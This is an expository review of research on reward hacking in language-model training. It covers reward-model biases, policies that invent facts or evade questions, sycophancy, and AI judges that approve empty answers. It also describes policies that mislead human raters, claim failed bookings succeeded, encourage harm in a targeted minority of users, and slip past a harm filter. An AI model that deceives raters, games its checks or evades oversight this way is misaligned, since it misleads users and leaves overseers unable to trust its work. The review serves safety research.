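Larger models show similar formatting habits. In three public model series with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of answers with such formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during DPO. It stayed flat in the next stage, where programs checked the answers and there was no reward model. This suggests that preference training caused the increase, though readers may well like some of the formatting.

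Length bias has a longer history, with Singhal and colleagues among those who documented it in 2023. Developers have since selected training data to remove it, and some recent reward models now err in the opposite direction. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested one older reward model, DeBERTa, and four recent ones on school mathematics problems. For each problem they had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded version of the correct answer. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the padded ones 477. This is how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one:

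| Reward model | Correct answer at normal length | Correct answer, padded |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

At similar lengths, DeBERTa did no better than chance, so its 83.7% on padded answers comes from rewarding padding. With the four recent models, padding a correct answer made it more likely to lose to a wrong one. This overcorrection against length is probably specific to some tasks. On RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, all five models still tended to score longer answers higher (rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.61), though those answers may also be better.

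Fein and colleagues also found that the reward models were weakly biased towards or against the writing styles of particular language models. They measured how likely each of ten language models was to write a given answer, relative to the other nine, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. The order of answer options also affected the reward models. When a question listed the options in a sentence, DeBERTa did better if the correct one came last, and the other four did better if it came first.

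### Invention, evasion and agreement

Formatting and length are easy to see, but policies also learnt exploits that a reader could miss. Wang and colleagues tested their policies on 300 ordinary factual questions and on 300 studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies that do not exist. To answer honestly about a nonexistent item, a policy would have to say that it could not verify it.

| Policy | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent items |
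|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before optimisation | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Llama, before optimisation | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen, with Qwen-based proxy | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama, with Qwen-based proxy | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen, with Llama-based proxy | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama, with Llama-based proxy | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Policies trained against the Qwen-based proxy learnt to answer nearly everything and to invent what they didn't know, which the base policies already did most of the time. The Llama-based proxy changed behaviour much more. Its policies mostly stopped answering and instead explained how the user could look the answer up. In a test only for invented facts, this would have looked like a gain in honesty, but the Llama policy now answered just 2% of ordinary questions correctly.

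The proxies' scores explain most of this. On the base policies' outputs, the Qwen-based proxy scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty. The Llama-based proxy scored the two equally on the Qwen policy's outputs, and after training it scored inventions about half a standard deviation lower. But the scores before training do not predict every result. On the Llama policy's outputs, the Llama-based proxy initially scored inventions 0.56 standard deviations higher, yet that policy learnt to invent less. Evasive answers may have scored even higher, but the comparison covered only invention and honest uncertainty.

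Other reward models also commonly give hedged answers low scores. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" at the start of correct answers and changed almost nothing else. On average, this made the five reward models score the correct answer above a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often. Even when both answers were wrong, the models usually scored a flat statement above a hedged one. On multiple-choice mathematics, the Llama-based Skywork model scored a wrong answer higher with the hedge than without it in only 0.7% of cases. Training a policy on such scores rewards it for sounding certain whether or not it is right.

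*HARVE* (2026) tests eight reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit the scoring. On average, the models scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. Removing hedges was among the most effective exploits. In pairs that used it, one model scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time, and another 40%. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse in most categories than several with 3 to 8 billion.

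A policy can be over-rewarded for a behaviour without learning to do it more. Wang and colleagues added hints to their factual questions, such as a user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer. Answers that followed the suggestion received about the same proxy reward as answers that did not, but their gold reward was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. The proxies clearly over-rewarded this sycophancy, yet the policies' tendency to follow wrong suggestions stayed within 9 percentage points of its starting level.

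The reason is that reinforcement learning responds only to differences in proxy reward. If agreeing with the user and correcting the user receive the same proxy reward, training favours neither, however much the answers differ in quality. The training prompts also rarely contained false suggestions, which might explain the result too. But they rarely asked about things that do not exist either, and the policies' behaviour on those questions still changed a great deal.

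Training against other reward models might well increase sycophancy too. Fein and colleagues took questions that each of their five reward models got right and added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The models then preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Wang and colleagues conjecture that policies would learn to agree more if agreement earned a higher score.

### Scores for reasoning steps

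Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. This should make bluffing harder, because a solution needs sound steps as well as a plausible ending. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested open process reward models for mathematics from Skywork and Qwen.

They first edited existing solutions, without any optimisation. Rewording, lengthening or shortening a solution lowered its score by at most 0.04 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the numbers in the question, so that the solution no longer fitted it, lowered the score by 0.85 with the Qwen model and 0.45 with the Skywork model. Style therefore had little effect on either model's scores, while some errors lowered them substantially. But deleting the question lowered the score by only 0.07 with Qwen and 0.20 with Skywork, and inserting a false assumption into the reasoning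 lowered it by only 0.15 with Skywork.

Tiwari and colleagues then trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, using only the process reward. With a Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of correct final answers never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learnt to answer every problem with the same sentence, which contained no mathematics.

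The way the scores are combined makes this possible. The Qwen model detects the first wrong step, so a solution's score is its lowest step score. A solution that makes no claims has no wrong step and can get full marks. The Skywork model estimates the chance of success at each step, and the last estimate is the solution's score. The policy trained against it learnt to write elaborate but wrong solutions.

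Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, to measure how much of the Skywork gain came from style. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The base policy averaged 0.246, so style accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after the rewording, but it probably didn't come from better mathematics either, since accuracy stayed near zero throughout training.

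Rewording had almost no effect in the earlier test on ordinary solutions, although that test used a larger Skywork model. A reward model that passes such a test can apparently still reward style once a policy has trained against it. The conditions were also unusually favourable to bluffing, because a policy this small can solve hardly any AIME problems and so had little chance of raising its reward by getting the mathematics right.

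### AI judges and empty answers

AI judges can approve answers with no content, even when they are given the correct answer. In many training set-ups, a judge receives a question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and only has to decide whether the two answers match. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that judges approved trivial answers at rates as high as 80% to 90%, though typical rates may be much lower. The judges included GPT-4o, Claude 4 and large open models, which newer models have since replaced.

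Policies can find this weakness without help. The survey describes a training run in which the policy stopped solving problems and wrote little more than the opening of an answer, because the judge accepted it. In a run from *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), the judge wrongly approved 216 answers over 500 training steps, and 200 of them were empty.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the study behind the survey's figures, concludes that medium-sized judges may balance accuracy and robustness better than larger ones. Prompting the judge to reason step by step before giving its verdict did not reliably help.

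## How training can mislead the people who rate

Any human rater would reject an empty answer, so an AI judge that approves one has misjudged what people want. But a reward model can also predict raters' choices correctly when the raters themselves are wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (the abbreviation stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback), keep these failures apart by distinguishing three scores. Write q for an output's true quality, h for the approval that raters give it, often under time pressure, and r for the reward model's score. On a common scale, the total error has two parts:

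r − q = (r − h) + (h − q)

r − h is the reward model's error in predicting the raters' judgements. More comparisons reduce it, provided that they cover the kind of output the policy now produces. h − q is the raters' own error, and more comparisons only make the reward model reproduce it more precisely. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a correct one. After 10 comparisons, there is a 5% chance that the correct answer has won more of them by luck. After 100, that chance is practically zero, and the reward model settles on scoring the wrong answer log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85 points, higher. Taking the majority vote of five independent raters makes things worse, because the majority would pick the wrong answer 84% of the time.

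Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking combines both parts into a single "proxy gap". That term is enough to describe the harm, but the two parts need different remedies.

### Agreement and truth

If raters reliably prefer the truth, then a reward model that scores flattery higher doesn't match their preferences, and more feedback will help. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used 266 misconceptions to test whether raters do prefer the truth. A user stated each misconception and asked for a comment. The possible replies were a plain correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic answer agreeing with the user.

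The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the plain correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 samples, as scored by another reward model.

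Crowd workers without internet access then compared the sycophantic answers with the explained corrections. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, so some of the error on hard questions came from the raters themselves. The 95% figure is harder to interpret, because raters never saw the plain corrections and the reward model may have scored the sycophantic answers higher as much for their longer arguments as for agreeing with the user.

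Using this reward model to select answers reduced sycophancy, but not by enough. Sharma and colleagues drew 4,096 answers per misconception from a policy they had told to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the answer the reward model selected was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal selector that always preferred the truth.

How strongly raters favour agreement depends on who they are and what the developer asks them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to grade how far the answers in three public datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was valid. Of these datasets, HH-RLHF contains choices by crowd workers, Chatbot Arena contains visitors' votes, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries.

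| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, because the user was right. The last column is more worrying for anyone who trains on Arena votes, but more encouraging for anyone who can choose their raters. However, the datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their raters. In Community Alignment, 70% of the pairs were equally agreeable, so annotators had no more agreeable answer to favour. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment, which is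 a smaller contrast than with ties included.

### Wrong answers that pass inspection

Wen and colleagues measured how training a policy on a model of raters' judgement affects the raters themselves. They chose two tasks in which correctness could be checked independently of the raters. In a reading task, the policy picked one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of a benchmark's tests, 34 on average. Both policies had 7 billion parameters.

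For the reading task, they used PPO against either a task-specific reward model, fitted to people's judgements of such arguments, or a general one, fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests, so they rewarded a program for passing the benchmark's two easiest tests. This rule correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as the raters' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49. Most of the rule's error therefore came from the raters' own mistakes, and very little from mispredicting their verdicts.

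The raters were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. Correct verdicts earned them more money. After training, they approved more outputs in all three settings, although correctness barely changed:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
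|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. After the policy was trained with the task-specific reward model, raters misjudged its answers to these questions more than half the time.

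The trained reading policy invented statistics and quotations that raters found convincing, while what the untrained policy invented was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The trained programming policy wrote tangled code, which encouraged raters to run a few tests instead of reading it. In one case, a rater found the error in the untrained policy's program, which passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests. The trained policy's program passed only 32.6%, but it passed all three tests the rater wrote, and the rater accepted it.

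When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and the policies misled raters much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

### The dispute over the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that the training was far from standard. In the reading task, the reward models scored arguments without seeing the passage. The policy saw only the first 480 or so tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of these openings contained too little information to answer the question. Because the policy usually couldn't know the answer and the reward model couldn't check it, sounding convincing was almost the only way to earn a high reward. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original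 set-up, the policy gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

They then gave the whole passage to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before it answered. They tried this only on the reading task with the general reward model, where accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking in this setting entirely to the missing text, but their own results don't fully support this. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling. So the newer model or the prompts had stopped the decline, and the full passages produced the gain. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters can't check long texts either, but the original paper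 doesn't mention this.

The rebuttal leaves much of the original evidence intact. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the task-specific reading experiment or the programming experiment, though they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short. People did approve more wrong answers after this training, but the reading results no longer show how often training would have the same effect if the policy and the reward model could see the relevant text. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in a production system trained on user feedback.

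### Feedback from users

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said the model had become overly supportive but disingenuous because the update focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, including to memory, had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

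Before the release, offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned with its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

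The A/B tests suggest that the new signal reflected users' preferences accurately, at least their immediate reactions. Users liked the model, so more thumbs-up data would probably have reinforced the mistake. OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment and published no experiment that isolated the signal's effect, so how much the signal contributed is unknown.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. The policy learnt to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another task, users described a temptation such as drugs or violence, and the policy learnt to encourage it.

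Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the simulated users in the second task reward such encouragement. The policy learnt to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This maximises approval because it gives each group the response it rewards. The behaviour is also hard to notice, since a random sample of 100 conversations would contain two of these users on average, and none 13% of the time. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the policy scored the same as the original model.

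The researchers designed these users to reward harmful answers, so the experiment doesn't show how many real users would. The 2% result matters because it requires only a small minority of such users. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to exploit. A policy normally has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators generally share.

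### Why approval cannot separate explaining from misleading

An explanation can raise approval by helping raters recognise a correct answer or by hiding a mistake. Suppose that half of a policy's outputs are correct, and that raters approve 70% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, or 55% overall. Overall approval would rise to 65% if clearer explanations raised approval of the correct outputs to 90%, or if misleading explanations raised approval of the wrong outputs to 60%. A developer can distinguish these cases only by looking at correct and wrong outputs separately, which requires a check on correctness other than the raters' approval.

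A policy's techniques don't show whether it is teaching raters or misleading them. Wen and colleagues' reading policy trained on approval argued more consistently and gave evidence that looked more relevant, as a good teacher would. Their policy trained on true correctness chose the right answer more often, but its arguments were unconvincing and left many raters unsure, so training on approval would have undervalued that improvement.

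One reply is that better-informed or assisted raters could tell the difference. This seems right where raters lack a particular fact. For example, a user who could see that the booking had failed would not believe the false confirmation. Chandna and colleagues' reading policy went from near chance to 72% accuracy once both the policy and the reward model had the full passage. Because they changed both together, the reward model's share of the gain is unclear. OpenAI's testers also sensed something that the A/B tests had missed.

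Wen and colleagues' programming raters put more effort into checking the trained policy's programs but made more mistakes. They spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds against 540) and wrote more varied tests. Wen and colleagues list other ways to help raters, including AI-written critiques, generated test cases and debates between models, but note that researchers had mostly not evaluated these on misleading errors. The team also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activations. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on programs from the team's own policy.

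When a model assists with oversight during training, the policy can also learn to get past that model. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the policy stopped lying and instead learnt to steer users away from booking, which the filter was worse at catching.

Raters can make mistakes even when they have all the information. A user who wants encouragement to take a drug can read an encouraging answer in full and still approve of it. An independent rater might judge that answer more accurately, but using one means giving the rater's judgement more weight than the user's, and counting approvals can't justify that choice.

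## Definitions of where legitimate optimisation ends

People who agree on how to measure quality can still disagree about when a policy has started to exploit its proxy reward. Suppose a policy begins training with a proxy reward and a gold reward of 0. Halfway through, its proxy reward is 1 and its gold reward is 0.6. By the end, its proxy reward is 2 and its gold reward is still 0.6. Wang and colleagues' rent-seeking experiments ended much like this. The policy is better than it was at the start, but the second half of training raised only its proxy reward. Definitions differ on whether this counts as reward hacking.

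### Can a higher score ever mean lower quality?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave what they describe as the first formal definition of the term. It applies to a pair of reward functions, a proxy and a true reward. The pair is hackable if some change of policy would raise the average proxy reward and lower the average true reward, and unhackable otherwise. A change that raises the proxy reward without changing the true reward does not make a pair hackable.

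Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room adds 1 point to the true reward. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable. A higher proxy reward means at least one more of those two rooms is clean, and skipping the kitchen can at most cancel that gain, so the true reward cannot fall. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, its proxy reward rises from 0 to 1 and its true reward falls from 2 to 1.

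This assumes that the robot always cleans the same rooms. If it can choose at random, even the better proxy is hackable. Cleaning only the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. Cleaning only the attic half the time, and nothing otherwise, earns 0.5 on both. Switching from the kitchen to the attic therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward by 0.5 each.

The general reason is that a policy's average reward is linear in its behaviour. For a single answer to a prompt, the average is the sum of each output's probability times its reward. For longer tasks, Skalse and colleagues replace the probabilities with discounted counts of how often the policy takes each action in each state. Every reward function that isn't constant therefore has one direction in which shifting probability raises the average fastest. If the proxy and the true reward have different directions,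 some small shift raises one average and lowers the other, and that shift is possible from any policy that gives every output some probability. No such shift exists if either reward is constant, because its average never changes, or if the directions are the same, because the two rewards then rank all policies in the same order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that these are the only unhackable cases over all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random). Their abstract mentions only the constant reward, and *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) repeats the shorter version. The true reward multiplied by two is a counterexample to that version, since it isn't constant and nobody can hack it. The omission makes little practical difference, because no learned reward model will match the true reward so exactly.

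A proxy reward can rank every output correctly and still be hackable. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3. A policy that always gives the middle answer earns 1 on both. A policy that gives the best answer 40% of the time and the worst 60% of the time has a higher proxy reward (1.2) but a lower true reward (0.8), so the pair of rewards is hackable. However, neither best-of-n nor the KL-penalised optimum would lower the true reward here, because both shift probability towards higher-ranked answers.

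The result still holds when the policies are restricted to those that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or nearly deterministic, but not when they are restricted to a finite list. With a finite list, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies must not all lie on one line between two patterns of behaviour. Along such a line, any reward that isn't constant either rises or falls, so a proxy can only match the true ranking or reverse it. The theorem guarantees only that an unhackable proxy exists, and a developer who fits a reward model to human choices has no reason to expect the model to be that proxy.

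The proxy in the test case is almost certainly hackable, but that was already true before training began. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects more generally that we cannot tell from hackability whether the resulting policy does good or harm. Skalse and colleagues write that their own definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked.

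### Worse than the base policy, or worse than before

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. The definition applies only if the proxy and the true reward correlate positively across the base policy's behaviour. This excludes proxies that never resembled the goal, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. They chose the base policy's true reward as the threshold because a mediocre result need not be hacking, but a developer whose policy falls below that level might as well have kept the base policy.

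In one test, a few autonomous cars regulated simulated traffic, and the proxy reward was average speed. With ordinary human driving, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. The optimised cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The true reward, based on total commute time, fell from the base policy's −2,280 to −57,380. The true reward also fell below the base policy's in the four other tests, including one with a language model, where it dropped from 16.4 to 9.2.

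*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out that it lets the proxy and the true reward diverge without limit wherever the base policy does not go, which is where a strongly optimised policy may end up. Laidlaw and colleagues consider this an advantage, because real proxies do have very large errors there. Both points seem right, but the correlation gives little warning of hacking. Even in Gans's example with three outputs, it is 0.82 under the base policy.

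Wahi instead compares each policy with the one just before it. If a step of optimisation raises the proxy reward and lowers independently measured quality, that is a signal of overoptimisation. Gans's example shows how this differs from a comparison with the base policy:

| Change | Change in quality | Now below the base policy? | Quality fell as the score rose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test case, second half of training | 0.6 → 0.6 (base: 0) | No | No |
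| Gans's example, β from 0.1 to 0.05 | 0.818 → 0.780 (base: 0.743) | No | Yes |
| Gans's example, β from 0.05 to 0.02 | 0.780 → 0.471 (base: 0.743) | Yes | Yes |

Neither comparison identifies the test case as hacking. Wahi acknowledges this gap, and also that the comparisons can miss an exploit that is present from the start. A policy may also have no quality to lose. Tiwari and colleagues' mathematics policy earned a high process reward with wrong solutions. Most people would call this reward hacking, but the policy's accuracy was near zero from the start and could hardly fall.

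An average can also hide a serious loss. Wang and colleagues' Llama policy, trained against the Llama-based proxy, almost stopped answering ordinary factual questions. But its average gold reward was higher after training than before, so it was not hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

Wang and colleagues can measure exploitation on a plateau because they separate rent from deadweight loss, a term from economics that here means the fall in gold reward from its peak to the end of training. That loss never exceeded 0.10 standard deviations in their main runs. In the test case the loss is zero, but the capture index is 0.7 for the whole of training and 1 for the second half. This is the most informative description of the plateau, but almost any training against an imperfect proxy produces some rent, and no particular capture index marks the point where optimisation stops being legitimate.

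### When the evaluator measures only part of quality

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, set a higher standard, the best result that the policy could have achieved with the same resources. They adapt an economic model from 1991, by Holmström and Milgrom, in which workers neglect tasks that their employer finds hard to measure. A policy divides limited effort among several dimensions of quality, of which the evaluator measures only some. If dimension i is really worth w and the evaluator pays r for it, the policy behaves as if its weight were:

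measured dimension: λr + (1 − λ)w

unmeasured dimension: (1 − λ)w

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's own goals, drives behaviour. Suppose that the evaluator measures polish but not accuracy, that w is 1 for both and that r is 1 for polish. The policy has 100 units of effort, and quality on each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it. An even split gives the highest total quality, 14.1. At λ = 0.5, the policy spends 80 units on polish and 20 on accuracy, for a total of 13.4. At λ = 0.9, it spends 99 and 1, for a total of 10.9.

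Wang and Huang prove that total quality is below the best possible whenever the evaluator misses a dimension and λ is above zero. They conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium, not a bug that developers can correct. They assume only that the policy behaves as if it were maximising these weights, not that it has intentions.

By this standard, the test case is hacking if the same training effort could have raised the gold reward above 0.6, which it very likely could have. But the claim that hacking is inevitable depends largely on setting the standard so high. A base policy with only 50 units of effort, split evenly, would have a quality of 10. The policy at λ = 0.5 would be a third better, and Wang and Huang would still count it as distorted.

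The result also depends on the evaluator ignoring some dimensions completely. If a single overall score equalled total quality, every dimension would affect it in the right proportion, and maximising it would lead the policy to the even split. This contradicts Wang and Huang's argument that a single score cannot solve the problem because it conveys only one dimension. However, a learned score is unlikely to weight every dimension correctly.

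Wang and Huang also propose a distortion index, the policy's weight on a dimension divided by its true worth. Developers could estimate it from a reward model before deployment to predict which dimensions a policy will neglect. In their model, dimensions with a lower index get less effort when they are otherwise alike. But the example contradicts their claim that a measured dimension gets too little effort whenever the evaluator rewards it at less than its true worth. If the evaluator rewards polish at 0.9 and λ is 0.5, polish gets 78 units instead of the ideal 50, because the weight on accuracy is even lower.

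They conjecture that a sufficiently capable policy would also put effort into making its outputs harder to evaluate. The tangled programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment had a similar effect, even though the policy was small, but nobody has shown that it sacrificed quality to confuse its raters.

### What the designer intended

Many definitions refer to the designer's intention instead of a true reward. The DeepMind article *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that meets an objective as written but misses the intended outcome. In one example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block over instead of stacking it.

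Krakovna and colleagues compare a loophole found in a block-stacking task with Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised experts and proved pivotal. Both solutions were unexpected ways of doing well on the given objective. Finding a loophole is a sign that the learning algorithm works, so its developer welcomes this ingenuity, but it is a problem for the reward designer, who wants the blocks stacked. They place such solutions on a spectrum and say there is no objective way to distinguish between them.

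Later definitions still don't settle where legitimate optimisation ends. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes reward hacking as an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. It separates faulty rewards from faulty environments but acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* extends the idea to ordinary use, treating the user's prompt as the proxy and their unstated intention as the true reward. That seems too broad, since an honest misreading of a vague request would then count as reward hacking.

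Designers may also have no view on a behaviour until they see it. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, gives the example of a model that edits a faulty test so that it accepts every correct answer, which a user might welcome. Another model might delete the tests after passing them, which doesn't affect the result but which most users wouldn't want. In the test case, training succeeded if the designers hoped only for a better model, but the second half of training failed if they meant it to improve the model further.

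Researchers also disagree about what "reward hacking" refers to. Some use it to mean that training rewarded a model for behaviour its developers would have preferred not to reward. Others use it for how a model behaves on a task, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers instead of computing them. A model may do this even in an evaluation that gives it no reward.

Reward hacking in the training sense, where a policy learns to exploit errors in its reward model, often occurs together with cheating on a task, because training that rewards cheating can teach a model to cheat. But a reward model that scores formatting or the word "genuinely" too highly can teach a model to overuse them, which is reward hacking in the training sense even if the model never cheats on a task. A model can also cheat although its training reward never favoured cheating, for example because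 training made it persistent and the persistence carried over. Cheating is therefore not proof of a faulty reward, and correcting the reward may not stop it. Investigators need the reward function and the training history to establish reward hacking in the training sense, but the task's instructions and a record of the model's actions may be enough to establish cheating.

### What a rule can attach to

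A rule against exploitation can attach to a technique, to the purpose behind it, to its disclosure or to its effect on quality.

A rule about technique might forbid editing test files or limit how many variants a developer may test. Whoever enforces it needs only a reliable record of what the developer or model did. But the rule treats repairing a faulty test like any other edit. It also can't separate the two halves of training in the test case, because the developer used the same algorithm and reward model throughout.

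A rule based on purpose could allow repairs and forbid cheating, but enforcing it requires evidence of why someone acted. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an exploit attempt only when the agent's commands show its purpose, such as returning stored answers by part name. The agent's stated reasoning can support a finding but is never required, because the amount of it that is visible varies widely between models. AI reviewers read every trial and people checked each finding, but eleven cases remained borderline, and the benchmark does not count them.

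*Incident-Arena* (2026) separates an agent's purpose from its success. An AI judge gives each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1, where 0.3 marks an attempt and 0.85 marks an exploit, typically a strategy for passing the checks instead of making the repair. The exploit counts as successful only if the agent also gets the reward.

Repeated cheating can be further evidence of intent. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models that kept a memory across games and had cheated once tended to cheat again. This makes an accident less likely, but habit could produce the same pattern. Wahi suggests planting test items whose official answers are deliberately wrong. A model that gives one of these answers may have seen the hidden answers. He treats such a result as a warning sign rather than proof of intentional cheating, because coincidence or a software fault could also explain it.

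To enforce a disclosure rule, an enforcer needs the developer's declaration and some independent record to check it against. Without that record, the enforcer can't see what the developer left out. Even a complete declaration doesn't show whether quality improved.

A rule based on a technique's effect comes closest to what people care about, but whoever enforces it must know how the technique changed quality. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes two ways people adapt to automated decisions. Gaming changes the score but not the quality that the score is meant to predict, while improvement changes both. A job applicant might contribute to more open-source projects because an employer's software counts them. This is improvement if contributing makes the applicant a better programmer, and gaming if good programmers merely tend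 to contribute more. By this definition, the policy in the test case improved over the whole of training but gamed the score in its second half. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a decision rule that rewards improvement requires solving a causal inference problem. They add that the label "gaming" usually reflects the interests of whoever operates the system.

The formal definitions also concern effects, measured against an assumed true reward. This lets a theorist define "worse" exactly, but Wahi calls the true reward an idealisation, and researchers have to substitute something for it. Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the true reward in their language model test. They did not train a policy on it, because they found that enough optimisation could hack it too.

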